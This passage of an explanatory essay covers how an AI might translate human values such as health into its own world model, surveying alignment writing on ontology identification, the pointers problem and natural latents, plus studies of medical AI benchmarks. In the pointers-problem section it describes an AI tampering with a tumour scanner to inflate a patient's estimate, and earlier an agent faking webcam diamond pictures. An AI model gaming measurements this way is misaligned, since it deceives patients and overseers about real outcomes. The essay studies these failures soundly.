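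Rose's distinction also affects whom a policy should reach. Each mother under 30 had a very low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of these mothers that they had about half of the affected babies. Happiness could work similarly. Suppose scores in a city of a million people follow a bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 23,000 people are then below 4. If quieter streets raised everyone's score by 0.3, the number below 4 would fall to about 14,000. Hardly anyone would notice such a small improvement, and a study of one resident would give the city little reason to pay for quieter streets.

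Rose called this the prevention paradox: a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. He also warned that when each person gains so little, even a small risk of harm can cancel the benefit. Residents with severe depression still need individual treatment after a city makes its streets quieter.

### The statistic or the people

All these descriptions depend entirely on facts about individuals, since the average can't change unless somebody gives a different answer, joins the population or leaves it. But a minister could want a high average for its own sake, or want the people to be happy and use the average to check whether they are.

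A minister who values the happiness statistic itself should be pleased when unhappy people emigrate, or when the survey office switches to a question that people answer more cheerfully. Few ministers would admit to wanting either, which suggests that most care about the people, at least when they think about it.

A finer test is to swap people's scores, like replacing a heart valve with one that works equally well. Suppose that in the town with scores of 8, 8, 2 and 2, the two happy people become miserable and the two miserable people become happy. The total, average and spread are unchanged, so someone who values only the statistic has lost nothing. Someone who cares about the people may agree that the town is no worse overall, but would still think that two of them had suffered a serious loss. The Global Flourishing Study can detect such a swap because it returns to the same people, whereas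 a survey that questions new people each year can't. Baylor University announced in *Waves 1 and 2 of the Global Flourishing Study* (2026) that anyone can now download the first two rounds of data.

A minister who cares about the people still needs the statistics. With a limited budget, he has to decide whether a large gain for one person outweighs small gains for many, and any consistent way of deciding is a form of aggregation. He also has to decide whether possible people count. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought we should make people happy but needn't care about creating more happy people. A minister who agrees has no reason to encourage births just because the children would be happy, but one who wants the largest total happiness does.

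Some people value the pattern itself. Someone who thinks equality is good in its own right must say that a change from 8, 8, 2, 2 to 2, 2, 2, 2 is an improvement in one respect, although it helps nobody. Others want a society whose members trust and look after one another, and these relationships may not appear in anyone's score. VanderWeele and his colleagues include a person's community in their definition of flourishing, but leave it out of their index because people in different cultures disagree more about what makes a community good.

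A minister who wants "a happy population" could have any of these wishes. To find out which, we could ask him whether he would be pleased if average national happiness rose because the unhappiest tenth of the population had left.

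## How could an AI translate an abstract value into its own model of the world?

A value like "stay healthy" refers to something in the model of the world that the speaker uses to make predictions. A minister can say whether he would be pleased if the unhappiest people left the country, because he and the person asking both think in terms of people, countries and happiness. An AI may predict the same society with different variables. Similarly, a medical AI might accurately forecast a patient's future from ten thousand numbers, none of which represents health. To help her stay healthy, it needs some way to translate "healthy" into those numbers.

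### Making diamonds

AI researchers have studied this problem using a goal much simpler than health. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a website about AI alignment, imagines an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. ("Ontology" here means the kinds of things that a world model contains.) The amount of diamond is easy to define, as the number of carbon atoms that share bonds with four other carbon atoms. Even so, there are two difficulties:

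- **Unknown substrate:** the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Carbon nuclei contain protons and protons contain quarks, but there may be something beneath quarks.
- **Unknown representation:** the programmers may know exactly what diamonds are, but not how to find them inside the AI's model.

People wanted to be healthy long before anyone knew about hormones or DNA, so their wish can't have depended on getting the biology right. But a doctor who knows exactly what a healthy kidney does may still be unable to find the kidneys in an AI's model that represents the body as ten thousand numbers.

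Arbital illustrates why the representation matters with AIXI, a theoretical agent with enormous computing power. AIXI considers a vast range of computer programs that could be producing what it senses, and relies most on those that have predicted well. AIXI's programmers know that each program's output predicts something like a webcam feed, but they don't know what the steps inside the program mean, so they can't tell AIXI to count the diamonds represented there. If they told it to maximize pictures of diamonds instead, it could put pictures in front of the webcam.

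Suppose the programmers only allow models that consist of atoms, in a format they can read, where carbon is an object of type 6. They can then tell the AI to measure diamond by counting type-6 objects bonded to four other type-6 objects. This seems to work until the AI's experiments reveal nuclear physics. None of its models contains protons, so its best explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself built from simple atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling the webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and it isn't clear what it would do in our universe.

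A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and gives no formula for it. The step also isn't purely factual. Once the AI knows about neutrons, it must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees after learning that they have some parts of a mind but not others. Someone could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still be unsure how much to care about the chimpanzee.

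A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the diamond example tempts people to write definitions by hand, which everyone agrees won't work for real human values. An AI that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same learning process after its model of physics changed, which is a good reason not to write the definition by hand. But learning from experience wouldn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts if nobody had ever had to decide.

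Arbital predicts that the problem will arise long before an AI discovers new physics, when the AI finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Similarly, a medical AI that compressed its ten thousand numbers into one thousand would have changed its ontology without learning anything new about biology.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Peter de Blanc proposed an explicit procedure for this translation in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He considers an agent that has just replaced an old model with a new one, each with a finite number of hidden states. The agent's actions move it between states, and its observations depend on its current state.

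Let U give the value of each old state, and let φ (phi) map each new state to an old one. The value of a new state s is then

U(φ(s))

If φ matches s to several old states with different probabilities, the value of s is the average.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes from old states to new ones. He wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. Suppose T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' predictions of what an action will do. Then he wants

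T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ φ

which reads from right to left: translate the new state into the old model, predict there, and translate the answer back. (This is close to the test for causal abstraction.) The same should hold in the other direction, and for what the agent will observe. A computer searches for the two maps that make the total mismatch as small as possible.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The last column below applies his map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four places.

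| Place in new corridor | Matching place in old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal at the right end stays at the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal, the third place, is harder to translate. In the old corridor, it was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new one, place 4 is one step from the right end and place 3 is two steps from the left end. The map gives full value to place 4 and half to place 3, but whoever set the goal may have cared about only one of the two descriptions, and we can't tell which from the corridor.

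De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind, needs too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. Ten runs of the search found several different solutions, and the one above was the best of them. The method also counts prediction errors about every state equally, whether or not anyone cares about that state. A map's high accuracy about coughs could therefore offset its errors about strokes, even though strokes matter more to a patient.

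### Satisfying the estimate instead of the value

A medical AI has to translate someone else's goal, unlike De Blanc's agent, which translates its own. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are a function of latent variables, which are quantities in a person's world model that she infers rather than observes. For example, a woman infers from her friend's smile that he is happy. She wants him to *be* happy, not just look happy, and she doesn't care about the molecules in his brain for their own sake.

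Wentworth models the person as choosing the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here X is everything in her world model, including things she will never observe, and u is how much she values it. E is her expectation, which she must calculate from her evidence. An AI could raise that expectation without improving what she values.

Take a woman who wants to stay healthy and has a yearly scan for tumours. With invented numbers, suppose she has a 10% chance of a tumour, and that the scan finds 90% of tumours and never gives a false alarm. After a clear scan, she should think the chance that she has no tumour is

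0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 99%

An AI can give a patient a drug that halves her risk of a tumour, or tamper with the scanner so that it always shows a clear result. She doesn't know what the AI has done, so she interprets her scan in the usual way.

| What the AI does | Chance that she has no tumour | Her average estimate of that chance after the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% |
| Gives her the drug | 95% | 94% |
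| Tampers with the scanner | 90% | 99% |

An AI that maximized her estimate would tamper with the scanner.

She might avoid this by judging the AI's plans instead of the results it shows her. Wentworth thinks this would help only if she could predict what those plans would lead to. Often she couldn't, and some of the AI's actions may not fit into her model at all, so she could judge them no better than a medieval patient could have judged gene therapy.

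Her behaviour is also an incomplete guide, because she may care about the happiness of people she will never affect, and none of her choices would show it.

The AI also has to decide whose model to use. For centuries, many European patients thought that being healthy meant having four humours (blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile) in balance. An AI that used their model would have bled them to restore a balance that, according to modern physiology, doesn't exist. An AI that uses a person's model repeats that person's mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the person's value may no longer refer to anything, as in Wentworth's example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

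### What the AI's estimates should track

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, separates several problems that people tend to run together in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). Here is how they might arise for an AI that a woman has asked to keep her healthy:

- **Amplified values:** she can't judge treatments well enough for the AI to rely on her verdicts, so someone has to say what a better judgement by her own standards would be.
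- **Compressed pointers:** her instruction is a few words long and has to direct the AI to everything she means by it.
- **Identifiability:** her behaviour is consistent with many different values. If she smokes, she may enjoy it, or she may hate it and be unable to stop.
- **Ontology mismatch:** the AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to health.
- **Manipulation:** the AI could change what she wants into something easier to provide.

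Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the identifiability problem. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong implying that an AI could easily learn the exact opposite of a person's values. A woman who is good at getting what she wants behaves just like one who wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it, and the two explanations are about equally simple.

Demski illustrates ontology mismatch with depression. People often talk about depression as a single hidden cause of symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep. Many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, much like Boyd's property clusters. Suppose people ask an AI to get rid of depression, and the AI understands every link between the symptoms but has no variable for depression itself. It shouldn't just convince them that their depression is gone. It also shouldn't switch to their cruder model,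 which would make its treatments worse.

Wentworth suggests treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation. Demski replies that even the most faithful translation may be bad, and that an AI should be able to tell when it is. He starts instead from the patient, who can come to believe that the AI judges her depression better than she does, just as she might believe this of an outstanding psychiatrist. He therefore proposes that the AI use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. The AI's estimate should correlate with the truth rather than with her estimate, because an AI could make the two estimates match by fooling her.

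That would rule out tampering with the scanner, provided she could learn enough about the AI to know that it does such things.

Demski also thinks people may need help deciding what they value after their model of the world changes. Someone who built his morality around pleasing his ancestors' ghosts, and then learns there are none, might keep his other values, drop everything he had justified by ghosts, or keep only some of it. He may not trust his first reaction. The patient who believed in humours has an easier choice, because he could feel whether he was getting better even when his theory of why was wrong.

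### Concepts that different minds might share

Translation would be much easier if an AI already used concepts like ours. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts, because those concepts summarize real patterns in that environment. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done most of the work of sorting the world before they hear the word. Separately trained neural networks also seem to represent many of the same things. (Those networks mostly learned from text and pictures made by people, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence about an AI that learned in some other way.)

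Wentworth and Lorell ask when one mind can be sure that its concept is translatable into another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas, and let Λ (lambda) be its temperature. Temperature is a natural latent because it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** the regions are independent given the temperature, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one region by examining the other.
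- **Redundancy:** each region reveals the temperature by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose that Alice thinks in terms of temperature and Bob uses some other variable. If Bob makes the same predictions about the two regions, and his variable explains everything that connects them, then his variable determines the temperature. This is because his variable must contain any information the regions share, including the temperature. Bob could therefore work out the temperature from it even if he had never heard of temperature.

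Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents offer this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since it trivially explains what X₁ has in common with X₂. For the guarantee to hold, he must then be able to calculate Alice's concept from X₁ alone. The same argument applies to X₂, so the concept must be calculable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

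The guarantee still approximately holds when there are small errors. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000, both batches will usually have the same majority result. Knowing the second batch's results leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

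In the toy body with eight equally likely states, "healthy" isn't a natural latent. Redundancy fails because glucose alone doesn't show whether a person is healthy. Mediation fails too, because if we know that a person is healthy but her glucose is out of range, both other measures must be in range. The three measures are independent, so they share no information for a concept to summarize. An AI could predict them as well as possible without having a reason to invent "at least two in range".

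Real measurements of health tend to be correlated. Suppose that healthy people pass any given test 90% of the time and ill people 10% of the time, and that the results are otherwise independent. A single test would give the wrong answer one time in ten, but the majority result of nine tests would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Two separate panels of nine tests would then almost always agree, and health would be very close to a natural latent between them. But real tests are also correlated for reasons other than overall health. Failing kidneys can raise both blood pressure and potassium, so an AI would need a finer concept, such as kidney function, to explain that correlation.

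A natural latent may not exist for a given value, and people may not value the natural latents that do exist. Even when two minds share a concept, someone still has to find out which word refers to it. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of dogs, whose general properties would be a natural latent between individual dogs. That latent could help an AI learn what "dog" means, but not whether a particular person wants one.

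### Would an AI think in our terms?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end in disaster, has written that an AI doesn't think with the same concepts we do. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this accounts for most of their disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, "keep humans healthy" couldn't reliably keep its meaning inside a powerful AI. The AI might protect whatever fits its own concept of a human, and replace us with something that fits that concept equally well but takes fewer resources to maintain. Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically correct about this, in which case he would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable.

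In a reply that appears to be his own, Yudkowsky takes a narrower position. He expects an AI to have something like our concept of an electron, but he expects less overlap for concepts about actions, and much less for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works. He counts human values among this last group, along with "easy to understand", which an AI might have no use for if nothing took it effort. He also suggests that more of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably point an AI at any goal, even one its model represents well.

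Another participant in the discussion answered that people's values affect what they do, so an AI that predicts people well has a reason to represent their values. This seems right for any AI that often deals with people. However, an AI could know people's values without respecting them, as a con artist does when he uses what his victims want to cheat them.

On this view, some parts of health would be easier to share than others. A kidney's filtering rate depends about as little on the observer as an electron does. Feeling well, or being able to do what matters to you, depends on what your mind is like, and an AI would probably have to learn that from people.

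### No single true level

Even if any good predictor would have a concept of health, an AI would still have to work out whether a particular person wants to be healthy. In *The AI is the model*, Charlie Steiner argues that no single level of abstraction is the true one for finding a person's wants. For example, Steiner wants to go to the gym, but an AI that describes him only as atoms won't find him wanting anything. It has to describe him as someone with desires, and it also needs the concept of a gym, because he doesn't want a specific arrangement of atoms. Describing a person more abstractly therefore requires describing his surroundings more abstractly, while keeping the details he cares about. Steiner compares this to the world of a tick, which consists largely of things to climb and warm mammals with a certain smell.

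Models that fit the man's past behaviour equally well can lead to different translations. If his gym closes, an AI that models him as planning for his health may suggest running, while one that models him as acting out of habit may find another gym that is open at the same time on Tuesdays.

Steiner concludes that we shouldn't expect to extract someone's values as a separate object and plug them into a planning system. A table rating every possible history of the world would be too big to build, so the planner would have to keep consulting the AI's abstract model of the person.

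The choice of model would matter less if people's preferences agreed at some higher level. Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about alignment, suggests that they might. For example, one person may love pizza and hate seafood while another has the opposite tastes, but both want tasty food. More generally, suppose one person ranks outcome a above b above c, another ranks c above b above a, and both dislike d, e and f. If we group the first three outcomes as A and the last three as B, both prefer A. Ruthenis speculates that at a high enough level, most people's preferences might converge on something like human flourishing.

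A critic replied that someone still has to choose between a, b and c. A marathon runner and a weightlifter may both want to be fit, but they need different training plans. At the highest level, everyone prefers "good" to "bad", but people disagree about which outcomes are good. Agreement on A is still useful when d, e and f are bad enough, because it rules them out. For example, few people would call someone in a coma healthy.

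Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks that values often change when people organize them under more general concepts, a process he calls systematization. Ruthenis had argued that someone who loves only Alice and Bob could come to support economic growth purely for their sake, without any change in ultimate values. Ngo imagines someone who cares about one particular gear in a machine. After learning that the gear drives a piston and that wear and repair keep replacing its atoms, this person ends up caring about *whatever* gear drives the piston.

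A woman may begin by wanting her own heart to keep beating, learn what hearts do, and end up wanting only that something pumps her blood. Ruthenis would probably say that she has learned what she valued all along. On Ngo's view, her value may have changed. The difference matters for an AI that plans to explain hearts to her, because the explanation would either help it serve the value she already has or change that value.

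### Inferring one value from another

An AI can't ask people about everything. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that it often doesn't need to, because people value many things for what they lead to. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from values that nearly everyone has, such as health.

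In his account, the value of an outcome is whatever value it has for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. He gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated to avoid flu. Suppose that flu has a value of −100 for her and no flu has a value of 0, and that vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, it is worth

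(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6

A flu vaccine would be worth nothing to Miriam if she were already immune. A system with information about her dislike of flu and her beliefs about vaccines could predict that she would want the vaccine, even if she had never been offered one.

De Font-Reaulx thinks that inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use people's behavior to work out what they want, usually misses this structure. A system using these methods might infer from Miriam's vaccination that she enjoys being vaccinated. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will avoid people with flu.

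De Font-Reaulx's approach still has to start from the things people value for their own sake, and those may be as varied as critics of simple theories of value think. It also relies on people's beliefs, which may be false. He asks what an AI should do for a man who values smoking only because he thinks it barely affects his health. The AI could follow the man's present wish or the one he would have if he knew the risks.

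### When the signs of health come apart

A man with a failing heart asks an AI to keep him healthy. One option is a mechanical pump. Many modern heart pumps move blood in a nearly steady stream, so a nurse may not be able to feel a pulse. The patient has to carry batteries and usually takes blood thinners. He generally can't swim, because a cable passes through his skin. In a hypothetical, more advanced version of this treatment, devices would also do the work of his kidneys and pancreas.

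| Sign of health | Before his illness | With the devices |
|---|---|---|
| Has a pulse | Yes | No |
| Heart, kidneys and pancreas do their usual work | Yes | No, devices do it |
| Glucose and waste products in range | Yes | Yes |
| Can climb stairs | Yes | Yes |
| Could survive a week without electricity | Yes | No |

Before he fell ill, an AI could have learned a lot about most of these signs from any one of them, which is roughly the redundancy condition. With the devices, his missing pulse suggests that he is dead and his climbing stairs suggests that he is well, so the AI can no longer recover a single fact called "health" from either sign alone. A method like de Blanc's might match him partly to "healthy" and partly to "dead", just as it split the middle of the longer corridor between two old places. That would describe him badly, because he is alive and can walk upstairs.

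The AI has to decide which signs matter, and it can't do so by studying the man's body more closely. His organs are diseased by Boorse's standard, but he may be perfectly healthy by Nordenfelt's, since he can do what he needs to do to be at least minimally happy. Under De Font-Reaulx's approach, the AI would work out why the man wants to be healthy. The devices give him what he wants if his goal is to climb the stairs to his granddaughter's flat, but they may take away much of what he wanted his health for if what he cares about most is his morning swim in a lake. Two men with identical bodies could therefore make the same request and need different treatments.

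His past choices may not help, because he has never had to choose between having a pulse and climbing stairs. The AI should therefore describe the options and ask him before the operation, as the surgeon does with heart valves. It should not steer him toward whichever answer is easiest to satisfy.

If he says a year after the operation that he feels healthy, he may have discovered that he never cared about having a pulse, or he may have come to mean something else by "healthy". Only the first would show that the AI had translated his original request correctly. Before the operation, the AI could ask him what would make him regret it and record his answer. It could later compare his life with that answer as well as with what he thinks now.

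## How well do present AI systems make the translation?

To keep the man with the failing heart healthy, an AI would need to recognize which situations count as healthy for him, predict which treatments would lead to them, and choose treatments to improve his health rather than something easier to measure. A system could have only some of these abilities. It might recognize exactly which situations count as healthy for him but be unable to predict what a heart pump would do. Or it might do both well and still choose his treatment by what it costs the hospital.

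### Recognizing a value in a story

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models connect abstract values to concrete events. It used six openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The ten values were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. The last two come close to health, which wasn't included.

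As a model reads, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at each of its layers. The researchers looked for the values in these numbers. For each value, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote 400 sentences about the value and 400 unrelated ones. A model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each word of the explanation related to the value. The researchers used these ratings to train a probe, a formula that estimates a word's rating from its activations:

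score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A negative result counts as 0.

The explanations were abstract, for example that patriotism means recognizing what unites a diverse people. The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining them, to concrete events. In one, children find a diary in an attic and spend hours working out what it says, and the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, a value's probe generally scored events involving that value higher than events involving the others. So the probes had found something in the abstract explanations that was also present when the models read stories.

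The probes found the same pattern in the models' own reasoning about events. That result is weaker, because the prompt told the models to analyse each event only in terms of human values. A model following this instruction may well name the value, which would make it easier to detect.

A probe can also find information that a model never uses. To check whether the models used it, the researchers steered them by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while a model reads. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, and b = 0. The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding twice the weights changes the activations to 3.2 and 2.6 and raises the score to 4.

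Models steered toward a value became more likely to say that an event was related to it, and more likely to choose an action that expressed it. Steering away from the value had the opposite effect. But steering hardly changed the models' answers about abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors inside a model. A more ordinary explanation is that the models were already almost certain about the abstract passages, so steering could do little to change their answers. The researchers had excluded the concrete events about which the models were almost certain.

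In some of the published examples, the models seem to react to words instead of values. Qwen3-8B at first answered, sensibly, that a story about a scientist driven by ego, not courage, was unrelated to courage. After being steered toward courage, it answered that the story was related because it mentions courage. The same model, even without steering, connected a story about an electricity grid under strain, and therefore not at rest, with the human value of rest. In another example, Llama3-8B was asked whether to accept a free dessert when already full. It chose option A, which was to accept, but described A as declining, so counting only the letters would record the opposite of what it described.

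The researchers also checked the probes against ratings from three more advanced models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found close agreement. This suggests that separately trained models have similar standards for what counts as an example of each value. It doesn't show that people would share those standards, because models wrote the training sentences, supplied the ratings and did the checking.

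### Do different models learn the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts agreement between models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested a related idea by checking whether language models and image models treat the same things as similar. For example, if an image model places a photo of a beach close to photos of harbours, a language model might place the beach's caption close to the harbours' captions. More capable language models matched the image models better, but the best match was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers left open how much of the gap is noise. They also compared concepts of things that people photograph, which leaves out values such as integrity.

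Yehudai and colleagues told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one thing, such as power or tradition, and then gave them psychologists' questionnaires. People who value one thing highly tend to value some other things more and others less. The models reproduced much of this pattern, with average similarity scores between 74 and 87 out of 100. Larger models weren't consistently better. The assigned value also affected answers about behaviour, such as which charities to support, roughly as it does in people.

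But the prompts described each value in words taken from Schwartz's theory, and the models were probably trained on a lot of writing about that theory. They may have been reproducing what psychologists have written about values in general. An AI that can do this may still be unable to determine whether a particular patient means "free of disease" or "able to swim in a lake" when he says he wants to be healthy.

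### Forecasting a person's diseases

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that forecasts diseases. It lacks the first ability and has only part of the second, because it does not forecast the effects of treatments. It treats a medical history as a language model treats a sentence, with each diagnosis as a word, and predicts which diagnosis will come next and when. The researchers trained it on 402,799 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It covers 1,256 diagnoses and death, and takes account of sex, body mass, smoking and drinking.

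The researchers measured the model's accuracy with a statistic called AUC. For two people of the same sex and similar age, one of whom later gets a disease, the AUC is the chance that the model gave that person the higher risk. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Test of Delphi-2M | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Next diagnosis, for people left out of training | 0.76 |
| Diagnoses ten years ahead | 0.70 |
| Later records from UK Biobank | 0.69 |
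| Danish records, without retraining | 0.67 |

Without blood test data, the model matched the risk scores that doctors commonly use for heart disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than a single HbA1c blood test.

It is also much better at forecasting for groups than for individuals. When it simulated the lives of more than 63,000 people from the age of 60, it reproduced the overall rates of disease at ages 70 to 75 well. But only 17% of the diagnoses it simulated for the first year were right for the individual, and after 20 years the figure was below 14%. Predictions based on age and sex alone got 12–13% right.

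Some of the patterns Delphi-2M learned reflect how records were kept. Doctors usually diagnose septicaemia, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospital, and UK Biobank lacks hospital records for some participants. Delphi-2M predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate for people who had any other hospital record as for people who had none. A health service could therefore lower this predicted risk by keeping patients out of hospital. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the model's patterns as causes that doctors could act on to change someone's future health.

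Delphi-2M is much like the physiologist who understood the toy body but had never heard the two-out-of-three rule. It can forecast which health events tend to follow others, but its training included nothing about which futures a person would call healthy. It also has no information about drugs or operations, so it couldn't compare a heart pump with a tablet.

Other models learn from records of treatment. In 2025, researchers working with Epic, an American company that sells health-record software, trained models on the records of 118 million patients, including their prescriptions and laboratory results. Across 78 tasks, they generally matched or beat models built for a single task. But doctors usually give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a model that only learns what tends to follow a prescription may rate a good drug as dangerous.

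Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, found that models trained on health records were the only major class of general medical model that learned from real treatment outcomes. The language models that doctors and patients talk to learn mostly from articles, guidelines and exam questions. One of the paper's examples is an 87-year-old woman who took diltiazem for her heart. The drug made her legs swell, her doctors prescribed furosemide for the swelling, and the furosemide worsened her low potassium. The doctor who recognized this stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI service for doctors, recommended more furosemide, and two versions of ChatGPT for medical use also missed the connection. This is a single case chosen by critics, but it shows how a system can follow respectable guidelines and still get the biology wrong.

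### What doctors count as a good answer

OpenAI had doctors do much of the translation in advance for HealthBench, a test it released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 doctors from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers to health questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the test contains 5,000 conversations. Most are synthetic but based on situations the doctors listed.

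Each criterion adds or subtracts points. If a man writes that he has chest pain, an answer might earn 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and lose 8 for suggesting that he wait until morning. An answer that met only the first criterion would score 10 out of a possible 15, or 67%. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, marks which criteria each answer meets.

When OpenAI released the test, The Decoder reported the company's claim that its latest models outperformed doctors on it. The test scores written answers against criteria, and doctors who reply briefly will probably miss some. The models were also unreliable. A model's score fell by about a third when the researchers counted only its worst answer from several attempts at each question.

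*InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 recent models, left out the original HealthBench because it no longer separated good models from one another well enough. It used a newer version, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations with clinicians and adjusts scores for the length of the answer. Vellum, an AI software company, lists these scores for the newer test:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
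|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% |

The figure for Astra may be out of date. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly, according to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

All ten of the highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed* scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions. They also tended to do worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. The criteria for communication may be easier to meet, but other tests also suggest that models are better at talking about medicine than at practising it. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives models realistic tasks in a patient record system, such as retrieving results, ordering what a patient needs and documenting the decision. GPT-5.5,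 the best model it tested, completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt and succeeded on all three attempts at fewer than a third of them.

A more basic question is whether meeting the criteria means being right. OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two doctors judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 66% of them. Nobody had an independent record of the truth for the rest, so Kaul and Khurshid worked out the two extremes:

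| In the cases without full agreement | GPT-4.1's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 is always wrong | 66% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 is always right | 100% | 79% |

We can't tell from the agreement figures whether GPT-4.1 is a much worse judge than the doctors or a much better one, though it is presumably somewhere in between.

Critics disagree about what the criteria should be based on. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link to medical evidence, and generates its own criteria from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid think doctors already rely too heavily on guidelines when they write criteria. They traced about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional to a guideline or similar document, although studies of actual care find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. Adding more criteria may not help much. *When Rubrics Fail*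 (2026) planted false claims in answers and tested whether the criteria could identify the altered versions. With more criteria, the original and altered answers tied less often, but beyond a certain point the criteria got no better at identifying the false one.

Kaul and Khurshid want researchers to judge medical AI by what happens to patients. They compare present practice to medicine's earlier reliance on surrogate endpoints. Of 789 published evaluations that involved treatment, 702 didn't use patients' outcomes as the standard. Robert Korom and colleagues did measure outcomes in a 2025 study of 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Later, 3.8% of these clinicians'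 patients said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a real benefit might have been hard to detect.

### Cost in place of need

Predicting the wrong thing can harm people, even when the prediction is very accurate. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

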